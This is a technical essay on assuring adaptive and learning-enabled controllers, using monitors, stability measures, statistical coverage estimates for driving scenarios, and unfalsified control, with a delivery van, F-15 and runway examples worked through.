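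This is a small test. A safe manoeuvre that was not in the 40 seconds of flight used to draw the boundary could look novel. It is also hard to decide what to do with an alarm. The network is meant to learn from damage, and data from a damaged aircraft are novel by definition, so blocking all novel data would prevent that learning. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, therefore used the size and duration of the novelty to separate brief disturbances, which they filtered out, from lasting failures, which the network had to learn.

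### Watching the network settle

The other monitors tracked whether learning was settling down. They borrow from a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov devised for proving that a system is stable. The engineer looks for a function $V$ that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else nearby, and never increases as the system runs:

$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \le 0$$

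If such a function exists, a system that starts near the desired state stays near it. If $V$ always decreases, the system also moves towards that state.

For the van, $V$ can be the squared error in its brake estimate, $(\hat b - b)^2$. Each stop removes a tenth of the error, so $V$ falls to 81% of its previous value, as long as the true value $b$ stays constant. If the road dries, $b$ changes and $V$ jumps.

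Nobody knows the true state of an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing surface, so Liu and colleagues instead calculated four measures of how well the network represented the data it was learning. Each compared distances inside the network with distances in the data. All four measures were low before the simulated failures and rose sharply when the failures occurred. They returned almost to zero within about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds, with the jammed stabilator, but took longer with the damaged aileron.

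These measurements are weaker evidence than a stability proof, which covers every path the system could take under the proof's assumptions. The monitor follows only the path the system is taking, and a value that has fallen for two seconds may rise in the third.

Even a correct stability proof covers only the network's learning, not whether the aircraft can still fly safely. The network could learn exactly how an aircraft with half an aileron behaves, and the four values would fall to zero, but the aircraft might no longer have enough control to land in a crosswind. Liu and colleagues recognise this, and leave an engineer to judge, after the network settles, whether the system has coped with the failure well enough to meet the aircraft's safety requirements.

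The meaning of these signals also depends on how the network learns. The stability monitors suit a network that updates after every reading. Liu, Cukic and colleagues found them unsuitable for a network that buffers data and learns in batches. They instead used a "validity index", which measures confidence in each of the network's outputs. They concluded that no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to reliably indicate that it is working correctly.

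### Combining monitors into one number

A pilot cannot watch several graphs while dealing with a damaged aircraft, so the West Virginia researchers also combined their monitors' outputs into a single confidence value. One method was Dempster–Shafer theory, in which each monitor divides its weight among "stable", "unstable" and "don't know". They used a version that averages these weights and combines the average with itself once for each additional monitor. They also tried fuzzy logic, which applies rules written by engineers to graded judgements such as "fairly high". They tested the approach on data from the F-15 simulator.

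Combining monitors in this way can greatly overstate confidence. Suppose four monitors each give 60% to "stable", 10% to "unstable" and 30% to "don't know". The combination rule assumes that the monitors are independent, so it counts their agreement as additional evidence and gives "stable" a combined weight of 96%. But if all four read the same network and go wrong together, as separately written programs often do, the other three add little evidence to the first, and the weight should be closer to 60%.

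### Estimating confidence during operation

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) calculates confidence in a specific claim about the plant, which is closer to what an operator needs than confidence in the learning. The example is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and a conventional controller steers to reduce that distance. The claim is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the line.

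The model assigns a probability to each range of possible positions. It updates these probabilities using the camera image, the network's estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for unusual images. It can also predict about two seconds ahead. If the probability that the aircraft is more than two metres off reaches 30%, the claim is withdrawn, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. The researchers and their industrial partners chose this threshold to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

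The model was tested in a flight simulator, in conditions that neither it nor the steering network had been trained on. The table gives the share of excursions beyond two metres that each missed, and the model's false alarms. The steering network in the first two rows was trained only in clear weather, and the other only in the afternoon.

| Test conditions | Excursions missed by the steering network | Excursions missed by the confidence model | False alarms from the confidence model |
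|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 99% | 1% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| Clear, 7:30 am | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows how misleading a tracking error can be. Under cloud, when the aircraft was more than two metres from the line, the steering network almost always estimated that it was within two metres. The controller calculated its tracking error from that estimate, so the error looked acceptable during nearly all the excursions. The confidence model did better because it was built from about 37,000 images with known positions. Its advantage depends on having such data, and it still missed a fifth of the excursions in clear weather at 11:45.

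More recent work tries to keep confidence from one set of conditions from hiding doubt about another. *CUBICS*, from August 2026, divides operation into situations, such as a dry day or a rainy night, and keeps a separate record for each. With $r$ correct results and $w$ wrong ones, it assigns

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+w+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{w}{r+w+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+w+2}$$

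Suppose a pedestrian detector has 990 correct results and 8 wrong ones on dry days, and 7 correct and 1 wrong on rainy nights. Pooling the results gives an error rate of about 0.9%. Keeping them separate gives an uncertainty of 20% for rainy nights and 0.2% for dry days, so an operator can see that eight results are too few to rely on. If the system cannot tell whether it is raining, *CUBICS* splits each new result between the situations in proportion to their probabilities. The method still needs someone or something to establish whether each detection was correct, so the controller's internal signals are not enough.

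### Inputs unlike the training data

The F-15 novelty detector was an early form of what engineers now usually call out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews its use in safety work and distinguishes several reasons a trained model may be unreliable. Its example is a car meant to read traffic signs on European roads.

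A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training images may have included too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign with many training examples because of how engineers set up the training. A detector that measures distance from the training images has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. It would probably not flag the sign with many training examples, even if the model had failed to learn it, because the sign would resemble those examples.

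Changes in the plant can escape such a detector too. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not, as when a vision system trained on daytime images has to work at night. With worn brake pads, by contrast, the van receives the same speeds and stopping commands as before, but the same brake pressure produces less deceleration. Monitoring the inputs alone would reveal nothing unusual, so the van's response has to be monitored as well.

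### What a silent monitor shows

A monitor may raise no alarm because nothing is wrong or because it has missed a dangerous state. How strongly the absence of an alarm indicates safety therefore depends on the monitor's miss rate $m$, the share of dangerous states in which it raises no alarm.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the van's brakes are dangerously weak on a given trip. A monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2% then stays silent. The chance that the brakes are weak falls to

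$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.20}{0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.98} \approx 0.2\%$$

If the monitor missed 99% of faults, as with the steering network under cloud, the chance of a fault when there is no alarm would stay at about 1%. Repeated readings without an alarm add less evidence than they seem to, because a monitor that misses a fault in one reading will probably miss it in the next.

The miss rate also weakens conclusions from a long record. If a share $p$ of trips is dangerous, the monitor raises an alarm for a real danger on a share $p(1-m)$ of them. After $n$ silent trips, the 95% bound on $p$ is therefore

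$$p < \frac{3}{n\,(1-m)}$$

| Miss rate | Bound on dangerous trips after 10,000 silent ones |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 20% | 1 in 2,700 |
| 78% | 1 in 750 |
| 99% | 1 in 33 |

The 78% in the table is the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate from the F-15 tests, in which the novelty detector caught both simulated failures. A detector that misses 78% of failures would still catch two out of two about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 failures, all of them detected.

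A fleet's log seldom contains that many dangerous failures, and if the monitor is the only means of finding them, the log omits the ones the monitor missed. Engineers therefore have to create failures deliberately, in a simulator or on a test track. The miss rate they measure applies only to the kinds of failure they thought of, and they might not think to include an arcing wingtip probe.

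## What ordinary operation leaves untested

Some gaps in a log remain however long the system runs, although ordinary operation does eventually produce failures that nobody thought to simulate. If a controller always reacts to the plant the same way, its log may never show how the plant would behave under a different reaction. A fleet that keeps to the same streets may never meet situations that are common a few miles away. Both gaps matter more when the controller learns, because learning changes how it reacts and may change the situations it meets.

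### Two vans with the same log

Suppose $y(t)$ is a van's distance from the middle of its lane at step $t$, and $u(t)$ is the steering correction. In a simple model, the next distance depends on both:

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t)$$

Here $a$ describes how the error would grow or shrink without steering, and $b$ how strongly the van responds to steering. Nobody knows either number. The controller steers against the error with a gain of 0.5, so $u(t) = -0.5\,y(t)$. Substituting this gives

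$$y(t+1) = (a - 0.5b)\,y(t)$$

The log provides information only about the combination $a - 0.5b$. The table compares two vans by the factor that multiplies the error at each step.

| Gain | Van A ($a=0.9$, $b=0.8$) | Van B ($a=1.5$, $b=2.0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.10 |

With a gain of 0.5, the error halves at every step in both vans. Learning might then lower the gain to 0.2, perhaps to give a smoother ride. In van A, an error of 10 cm still shrinks to less than 1 cm in eight steps, but in van B it grows to 21 cm and keeps growing.

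A year of driving at the old gain could not have separated the two, because the log would never contain two different corrections for the same error. Gusts and bumps don't help, since they change the error but not the rule for correcting it.

A small change in gain does separate them. At a gain of 0.45 the factors are 0.54 and 0.60, and in gusty conditions about 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps a second, are enough to distinguish them reliably. If the controller learns in small stages, someone checking the plant's response at each stage can therefore detect the danger before the gain reaches 0.2. A weekly update that moves the gain straight to 0.2 leaves no opportunity for this check.

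A model of a plant estimated from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that the adaptive algorithm recommends can make the system unstable. Anderson (2005) includes this among the classic difficulties of adaptive control in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*.

### Persistent excitation

An input is persistently exciting if it varies enough for the data to determine the plant's unknown parameters. Markovsky, in *Closed-loop data-driven simulation*, gives the formal definition for linear plants. Cut the recorded input into overlapping windows of $L$ steps and write each window as a column of a matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order $L$ if no row of the matrix is a combination of the other rows. For $L = 2$ the matrix is

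$$\begin{pmatrix} u(1) & u(2) & \cdots & u(T-1) \\ u(2) & u(3) & \cdots & u(T) \end{pmatrix}$$

A constant input fails this test because the two rows are identical. The van's steering in still air also fails, because each correction is half the one before, so the second row is half the first. By Markovsky's theorem, order 2 is enough to predict one step of this plant under a different controller, and order 11 is enough for ten steps.

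The theorem assumes data without noise and a linear plant that never changes, which Markovsky admits is unrealistic. The van violates the noise-free assumption because gusts disturb it. The gusts make its corrections irregular enough to pass the test, but the data still can't separate $a$ from $b$ because every correction is −0.5 times the error. In a feedback loop with disturbances, engineers need some input that varies independently of what the plant has just done.

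The brake estimate $\hat b$ from earlier is easier to learn because it is a single unknown that any stop reveals. But a month of gentle stops at 10 bar reveals little about an emergency stop at 80 bar if the brakes respond differently when pressed hard.

### Calm driving, then a burst

Poor excitation can also make a controller unstable without anyone changing its design. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, studied several widely used estimation algorithms and found that the system's variables could suddenly swing widely and then settle again. In quiet operation the data hardly constrain the learned parameters, so small disturbances slowly push them away from their true values until the loop becomes unstable.

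Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces the problem to a system with one learned parameter. Adapted to the van, it has a steady crosswind $d$ that the designers left out of the controller's model:

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + u(t) + d$$

The controller keeps an estimate $\hat a$ and steers by $u(t) = -\hat a\,y(t) + r$, where $r$ is the position it should hold. The van then moves according to

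$$y(t+1) = (a - \hat a)\,y(t) + d + r$$

After each step, the controller compares the new position with its prediction and corrects the estimate. If $e$ is the prediction error, the rule is

$$\hat a_{\text{new}} = \hat a + \gamma\,\frac{y\,e}{\alpha + y^2}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the speed of learning. The model has no term for the wind, so the rule changes $\hat a$ instead, and it stops only when the van is exactly on target. That happens when $a - \hat a = -d/r$. But the loop is stable only while $a - \hat a$ lies between −1 and 1.

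Suppose $d$ is 0.1. If the target is 1, the estimate settles where $a - \hat a$ is −0.1, which is harmless. If the target is 0.05, $a - \hat a$ heads for −2, where the van would swing to alternate sides and double its error each time. Only the larger target excites the loop enough to keep the estimate near the truth. Espana and Praly (1993) make the related point that bursts can persist even with an exciting signal if it has too little energy.

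With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, an estimate that starts correct takes about 2,300 steps to drift to the edge of stability. Over those steps, the van's distance from its target falls from 0.10 to 0.025. An assessor watching the tracking error would see steady improvement until the van began to swing. Once the swings are large enough, they outweigh the wind in the learning rule and push the estimate back, so the van steadies and the drift starts again.

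Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not have this slow instability. The instability undermines the reasoning behind the $3/n$ bound, which assumes the same probability of failure on every demand. At step 2,000 the van has no recorded failures but is close to its first burst. Only a log of $\hat a$ would show the estimate moving steadily while nothing else happened.

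### Probing, dead zones and frozen learning

Engineers can restore the missing excitation by adding a small random signal $v(t)$ to the controller's output and logging it. In the two-van example, the steering becomes $u(t) = -0.5\,y(t) + v(t)$. Engineers can then find $b$ from the van's response to $v$ and compute $a$ from the known value of $a - 0.5b$.

If the gusts have a standard deviation of 1 and the probe 0.1, it takes about 1,100 steps to tell van A from van B reliably. The probe adds about 2% to van B's wandering, which passengers would hardly notice. At a gain of 0.2, the error is multiplied by $0.5 + 0.3b$, so the van is stable if $b$ is below 1.67. Confirming that a van with $b = 1.6$ is stable takes more than 300 times as many steps as telling van A from van B, because 1.6 is so close to the limit. Doubling the probe's size cuts the time to a quarter but disturbs the ride more.

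A probing signal is a small test carried out during operation. Engineers choose the input, as they would on a test track, but they have to keep it small because there are passengers on board and other people on the road. A small probe cannot show how the tyres behave near the limit of their grip. Other disturbances can also be mistaken for the response, as electrical noise was for the oscillation that the MH-96 itself generated.

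Another remedy is a dead zone, in which the controller ignores prediction errors below a threshold. In the crosswind example, a threshold of 0.1 stops the drift before it starts. But designers have to know how large the disturbances can get to set the threshold, and a crosswind of 0.3 would still push the estimate past the stability limit. The controller also stops correcting real errors inside the zone. If the delivery van ignored deceleration errors of up to 0.3 m/s², it would never adjust to brakes 10% weaker than expected, because they produce an error of 0.3 m/s² at its usual deceleration of 3 m/s².

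Engineers can also stop adaptation whenever the inputs are too uniform to learn from. This prevents drift and makes the evidence easier to use, because the log covers a single fixed controller while learning is off. However, if the plant changes during a long period of uniform inputs, the controller will have an outdated estimate in the next emergency. For example, if a van's brakes corroded during a month of motorway trips, its controller would still be relying on the old brake estimate at the first junction.

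### How often something new turns up

An operator can also estimate how often the fleet will encounter new traffic situations in a town. The estimate is based on the situations that have appeared only once in the log, so it doesn't require a list of the missing ones, which nobody can produce.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the operator sorts 10,000 trips by the most unusual situation on each, and 25 situation types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip brings a new type is

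$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{25}{10{,}000} = 0.25\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of trips. To see why this works, imagine shuffling the trips and looking at the last one. It is new compared with the others only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, and that is true of 25 trips in 10,000. Statisticians call the total probability of everything unseen the missing mass, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains.

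If another dozen types appeared exactly twice, the typical error of this estimate is about 0.07 percentage points. For the least favourable mix of situations, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error at about $0.61/n$, which for 10,000 trips is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points.

The estimate gives the total frequency of unseen types but not how many there are, and that number determines how fast an operator will find them with further driving. The table compares two towns where the operator would get the same estimate.

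| | 68 rare types, each on 1 trip in 10,000 | 2,500 rare types, each on 1 trip in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Rare types seen once in 10,000 trips | 25 | 25 |
| Rare types seen twice | 12 | 0 |
| Rare types not yet seen | 25 | 2,475 |
| Chance that the next trip is new | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| The same chance after 100,000 trips | Below 0.001% | 0.23% |

Ten times as much driving finds nearly everything in the left-hand town but makes almost no difference in the other. The number of types seen twice is an early clue to which town the operator is in.

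The right-hand column is a simple case of a heavy tail, in which a large number of very rare situations add up to a noticeable share of all driving. Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing could fail against such a tail, because each fix removes so little of the total. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost more than any company can afford, even when all evidence on the known hazards is good.

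### Frequency without severity

The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new types of situation are. A new type may be a sofa on the verge or a child on a sledge crossing the road. If one new situation in 1,000 ends in a collision, a 0.25% chance of meeting one on each trip adds one collision in 400,000 trips. If one in ten does, the same chance adds one collision in 4,000 trips.

Software testers face a similar problem with programs that have many kinds of behaviour. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats these kinds of behaviour as species and the tester as an ecologist sampling a forest. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has yet exposed an error, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because the first error would be a new kind of behaviour. For a van without a collision, this bound is correct but not much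 use, because it is 0.25% per trip, while the clean record alone gives a bound of 0.03%.

Foretellix's *ADS residual risk* (2021), a blog post from a company that sells testing tools for automated vehicles, objects that a vehicle's residual risk is the probability of each remaining fault times its severity. Böhme agreed in correspondence with the company that his definition would need to be extended to cover severity. The car industry has good reason to want this extension because, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the safety standard ISO 21448 requires developers to show with sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

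*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives a formula that multiplies the probability of each thinly covered situation by a weight for its consequences. An engineer can choose a sensible weight for a situation that has occurred once or twice, but has to guess the weight for one that has never occurred.

### Applying the idea to driving scenarios

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) proposed a rule for deciding when a list of scenario types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, is complete. They add one imaginary type to the list, give it a small probability, and run many simulations, each drawing types at random until every type has appeared. If the real log is longer than 99% of these simulations and contains no new type, they treat the list as containing every type at least as probable as the imaginary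 one.

In one example, a log of 50,000 highway scenarios contains 45 types. This is long enough to rule out a further type with a frequency of at least one in 10,000, which takes 46,561 scenarios. Ruling out a type with a frequency of at least one in 100,000 would take about 513,000. These figures are close to those from the formula for accident-free trips at 99% confidence, $4.6/p$, because waiting for the rarest type takes up most of the simulation.

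The rule limits the frequency of any single missing type, not of all missing types together. The town with 2,475 unseen types could pass it, because each type is far rarer than one in 10,000. Good–Turing estimates their combined frequency and would reveal the problem. Hauer and colleagues also assume that successive scenarios are independent, and three of their four sets of frequencies are invented. They warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

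In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to drone recordings of German highways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes of up to nine vehicles into 64, 128 or 253 types. The table gives the number of scenes needed for 95% confidence that no type above a given frequency is missing.

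| Types in the list | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The network learned its types from 9,841 scenes, which is enough only for the coarsest list and the easiest target. The same recordings can therefore count as complete or incomplete depending on how finely someone divides them. Coarse types need less data but may group a gentle merge with a dangerous one, and Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable measure for choosing how many types to use. They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common, so the frequencies of the types differ from those on a real highway.

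Pal and colleagues' results, from wearable sensors and hospital records, depend in the same way on how finely the states are divided. With finely divided states, about 95% of operation in both fields fell in states with fewer than five examples. But they calculated this share from observed frequencies, which give zero probability to any state that never occurred. Their figures therefore leave out the unseen situations that the Good–Turing estimate was designed to capture.

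Other researchers count coverage against a list drawn up beforehand. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) searched about 120 hours of driving data from each of two cities for particular combinations of road and traffic. Roundabouts were the rarest road layout in both, with 508 occurrences in Singapore and 219 in Boston. Such a count shows engineers where to collect more data, but someone still has to decide how many roundabouts are enough. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) also examines whether collected scenarios cover the conditions a vehicle is meant for. Roßberg and colleagues object that this approach describes scenarios with predefined tags, so it cannot detect a scenario that no tag covers. In a thesis on the StreetWise scenario database, Celin instead used estimators from biology to work out how many classes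 of scenario there might be in total.

### When learning changes what the van meets

All these estimates assume that future trips come from the same mix as past ones. A similar assumption fails in some software testing. Programs called greybox fuzzers keep any random input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it, so their chance of finding a particular error rises as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* found that estimators designed for an unchanging mix of random inputs substantially understate the risk in this case. A tester who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

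A van doesn't search for trouble in this way, but learning can still change the situations it meets. If it learns to merge into smaller gaps, other drivers will brake, swerve or refuse to give way in situations that the old log doesn't contain. An operator can watch for this by counting new types of situation after each update. If the mix of situations hasn't changed, the next 10,000 trips should produce no more than about 25 new types. If they produce 60, the 0.25% estimate no longer applies to the updated van.

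## Rejecting a new controller with data from the old one

An operator about to install an update usually has a long log recorded under the previous software. Before the update controls any vans, the operator can sometimes use this log to prove that it would fail, though the log can't show everything the update will do. *The unfalsified control concept and learning* (Safonov and Tsao, 1997) builds a theory on this idea. Its method needs no model of the plant. It checks each candidate controller against recorded inputs and outputs and discards those that would have broken a performance limit. The remaining candidates are called "unfalsified". *Unfalsified Control Theory*, a reading list from the University of Southern California, includes design studies for a missile autopilot and a robot arm.

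### The command that would have produced the log

Suppose a van steers by $u = K(r - y)$, where $r$ is its commanded position in the lane, $y$ its actual position and $K$ the gain. The log contains $u$ and $y$, recorded with a gain of 0.5. To test another gain, the assessor works out which command would have made it produce the recorded steering at the recorded positions. Solving for $r$ gives

$$\tilde r = y + \frac{u}{K}$$

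This is the fictitious reference signal, a command that nobody gave. If someone had given it, the new gain would have produced exactly the same steering as the old one, and the van would have moved in the same way. The assessor therefore knows how the new gain would have performed for that one command.

In a short record, the van receives a command to move one metre to the left to pass a parked car.

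| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position $y$ (m) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Steering $u$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Suppose the operator requires that, over four steps, the squared tracking errors and squared steering add up to no more than half the squared commands:

$$J = \frac{\sum \left[(\tilde r - y)^2 + u^2\right]}{\sum \tilde r^2} \le 0.5$$

With a gain of 0.25, the first fictitious command is 0 + 0.5/0.25, or 2 metres. The other values follow in the same way.

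| Gain | Fictitious commands (m) | $J$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00, 1.50, 1.25, 1.13 | 0.62 | Ruled out |
| 0.5 (in use) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.42 | Not ruled out |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 | 0.27 | Not ruled out |
| 3 | 0.17, 0.58, 0.79, 0.90 | 0.21 | Not ruled out |

The violation counts against the gain of 0.25 whatever the van's dynamics are, even if they are nonlinear. It also counts if gusts pushed the van during the recording, because the new gain, given the fictitious command and the same gusts, would have produced the same log. But the rejection holds only if the van has not changed since the recording and the operator meant the limit to apply to commands like the fictitious one. If the limit covers only steady one-metre shifts, failing on a command that starts at 2 metres and falls to 1.13 is no reason to reject the gain.

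### Why passing the test means little

The gain of 3 has the best score in the table, but it would send the van off the road. Suppose that, unknown to the assessor, the van moves sideways by exactly $u$ metres at each step. With a gain of 3, each error is then −2 times the previous one. A constant command of one metre would take the van to 3, −3, 9 and −15 metres, and $J$ would be about 212 instead of 0.21.

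The score is so good because this gain happens to be able to follow the fictitious command steadily. With any other command, the difference would double at every step. The log doesn't show this doubling because the old gain kept the van steady throughout. Raising the gain further doesn't help the assessor either, since $J$ stays near 0.2 however high the gain is.

Markovsky, in *Unfalsified control of linear time-invariant systems*, analyses the same kind of plant in continuous time and shows that a record of its response to a constant command may never rule out any other gain, including one that steers away from the target. A gain of −1 would steer the van away from its target, yet it passes on the van's record with a $J$ of 0.49.

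Markovsky attributes the weakness to the test deriving only one possible run of the new controller from the log. If the assessor also knows that the plant is linear and does not change over time, and the data are persistently exciting, the assessor can shift and combine pieces of the record to find the plant's response to any command. For the van, it is enough to know that $y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t)$. The first step then gives $b = 1$ and the second gives $a = 1$, so the assessor can calculate that a gain of 3 multiplies the error by −2. The command to move over supplied the variation missing from the log of the two vans in still air.

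How strongly a result with no violations supports the new controller therefore depends heavily on what the assessor knows about the plant, while a violation is strong evidence against the controller regardless of that knowledge.

### How the method chose a destabilising gain

In the adaptive version of unfalsified control, an algorithm keeps calculating a cost like $J$ for every candidate and switches to the one with the lowest. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, a 2007 conference paper, tried a published version of this algorithm on a very simple plant:

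$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y + u$$

Without a controller, this plant diverges from zero. The algorithm could choose between a gain of 2, which stabilises the plant, and a gain of 0.5, which doesn't. It started with the gain of 2 and could switch every five seconds. The command was $\sin t$, which never exceeds 1.

At the first opportunity, it replaced the good gain of 2 with the bad gain of 0.5, because once the plant has settled under the gain of 2, the cost formula gives about 5 for that gain and only 2 for the gain of 0.5. As with the van, the bad gain looks better while another gain is controlling the plant.

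While the bad gain was in control, the signals grew and that gain's cost rose, and the algorithm eventually went back to the good gain and kept it. How long this took depended on the plant's initial state.

| Starting state | Time under the bad gain | Largest plant input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 seconds | 4.05 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 7,483 |
| 50 | 25 seconds | 55,000 |
| 120 | 35 seconds | 1,228,000 |

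The delay grows because the cost is the highest value reached so far. A plant that starts at 120 needs a large input to bring it back, and this permanently raises the good gain's cost. The algorithm then keeps the bad gain until the bad gain's cost is even higher.

Later papers from the same group give 1.228 × 10⁶ as the response to a command of size 1, without mentioning the starting state of 120. The input stayed below 5 when the starting state was zero. The example still proves the main point, because the algorithm inserted a destabilising gain in all these runs, and no limit on the delay holds for all starting states.

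Letting the algorithm switch more often only partly solved the problem. Starting from a state of zero and choosing a controller every second, it switched four times and spent a total of seven seconds under the bad gain. When it chose every tenth of a second, it switched six times and spent 2.5 seconds there. Dehghani and colleagues also proved that the cost of a destabilising controller can stay bounded indefinitely while a different controller is in the loop, so the data may not reveal the danger until the destabilising controller is used.

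### Stable in the end

The counterexample doesn't contradict the guarantee that the method's developers had already published. In *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* (2005), Wang, Paul and colleagues define a property of cost functions called cost-detectability. A cost function has this property if, once the algorithm has stopped switching, the final controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the data show no instability. An unstable final controller would therefore show up as a cost that grows without limit.

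They prove that a standard family of cost functions has this property if the fictitious reference for every candidate can be calculated without small errors growing. If at least one candidate can also stabilise the plant, the algorithm switches only a finite number of times and ends with a stable system. Nothing else about the plant needs to be known, and it may be nonlinear or of any complexity. In *Safe Adaptive Switching Control* (2008), published after the counterexample, Stefanovic and Safonov also assume that the problem can be solved. They describe the task as finding a stabilising controller that is asymptotically optimal, meaning optimal in the long run.

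The definition of stability leaves room for what happens before then. For an input $v$ and an output $w$, Wang and colleagues require constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ such that

$$\|w\| < \beta\,\|v\| + \alpha$$

where the bars measure a signal's total size up to any given time. The constant $\alpha$ may depend on the starting state and on everything that happened before the last switch. A plant input of a million satisfies the definition as long as $\alpha$ is large enough to cover it.

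The two sides use "safe" differently. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it always eventually stabilises the plant when any candidate controller can. Dehghani, Anderson and Kennedy, in *Practical Novel Tests for Ensuring Safe Adaptive Control*, reserve the word for methods that never insert a destabilising controller, even temporarily. A vehicle needs the stricter kind of safety because it may not survive a temporary loss of stability. The X-15-3 began to break up seventeen seconds after its pilot lost control, and in the worst run the bad gain stayed in the loop for about twice that long.

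The mathematics also assumes that the actuators can deliver any input. Suppose the actuator in the counterexample could supply at most 100. Once $y$ passed 100, it would keep growing even with the actuator at its limit, and no controller could bring it back. In the run that started at 10, $y$ passed 100 long before the algorithm returned to the good gain, so eventual stability would have failed too.

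The question has some practical relevance because *Cost Detectability and Stability of Multiple Model-Based Adaptive Controllers* proposes using unfalsified control to verify adaptive controllers during operation in safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Several adaptive schemes would run in parallel, and the data would determine which one controls the system.

Dehghani and colleagues concede that there may be no better method when nothing is known about the plant. But they point out that engineers usually know something about it, and that assuming one candidate controller will work already implies some knowledge.

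### Testing a replacement before it takes over

An operator usually knows that the current controller keeps the plant stable. Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues (2009), in *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data*, use this knowledge to test a replacement before inserting it. They calculate the fictitious command as before, but examine how it responds to the real command rather than whether one record breaks a performance limit.

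The simplest of their tests would have caught the bad gain in the counterexample. When the command changes from 0 to 1 with the gain of 2 in the loop, $y$ is at first 0 and $u$ is 2, so the fictitious command for the gain of 0.5 is 0 + 2/0.5, or 4. When the plant settles, $y$ is 2 and $u$ is −2, and the fictitious command is 2 − 2/0.5, or −2. Its sign has changed, which proves that the gain of 0.5 would be unstable. Holding the plant at +2 with that gain would require a command of −2, and even the slightest disturbance would drive the plant away from +2. For a gain of 3, which is stable, the fictitious command starts at 0.67 and settles at 1.33.

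Dehghani and colleagues tried the test in a simulation where an adaptive scheme proposed a slightly faster controller, with a bandwidth of 2.1 radians a second instead of 2. The fictitious signal settled at −0.0711, so they rejected the controller. A direct calculation confirmed that it was unstable, with an error that would have grown by about 1.4% a second and doubled every 51 seconds. A short trial of the new controller might therefore have looked normal.

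Passing the sign test is not enough, because two unstable modes can cancel each other's effect on the sign. A fuller test uses the ratio of the fictitious command to the real one at each frequency. If $P$ is the plant's response at a given frequency, this ratio, scaled to equal 1 at very high frequencies, is

$$T = \frac{1 + K_{\text{new}}P}{1 + K_{\text{old}}P}$$

$T$ is a complex number that represents both the size and timing of the response. The new loop is stable exactly when $T$ never reaches zero and makes no net turn around it as the frequency rises. Engineers can measure $T$ by adding small oscillations to the command, without using the new controller.

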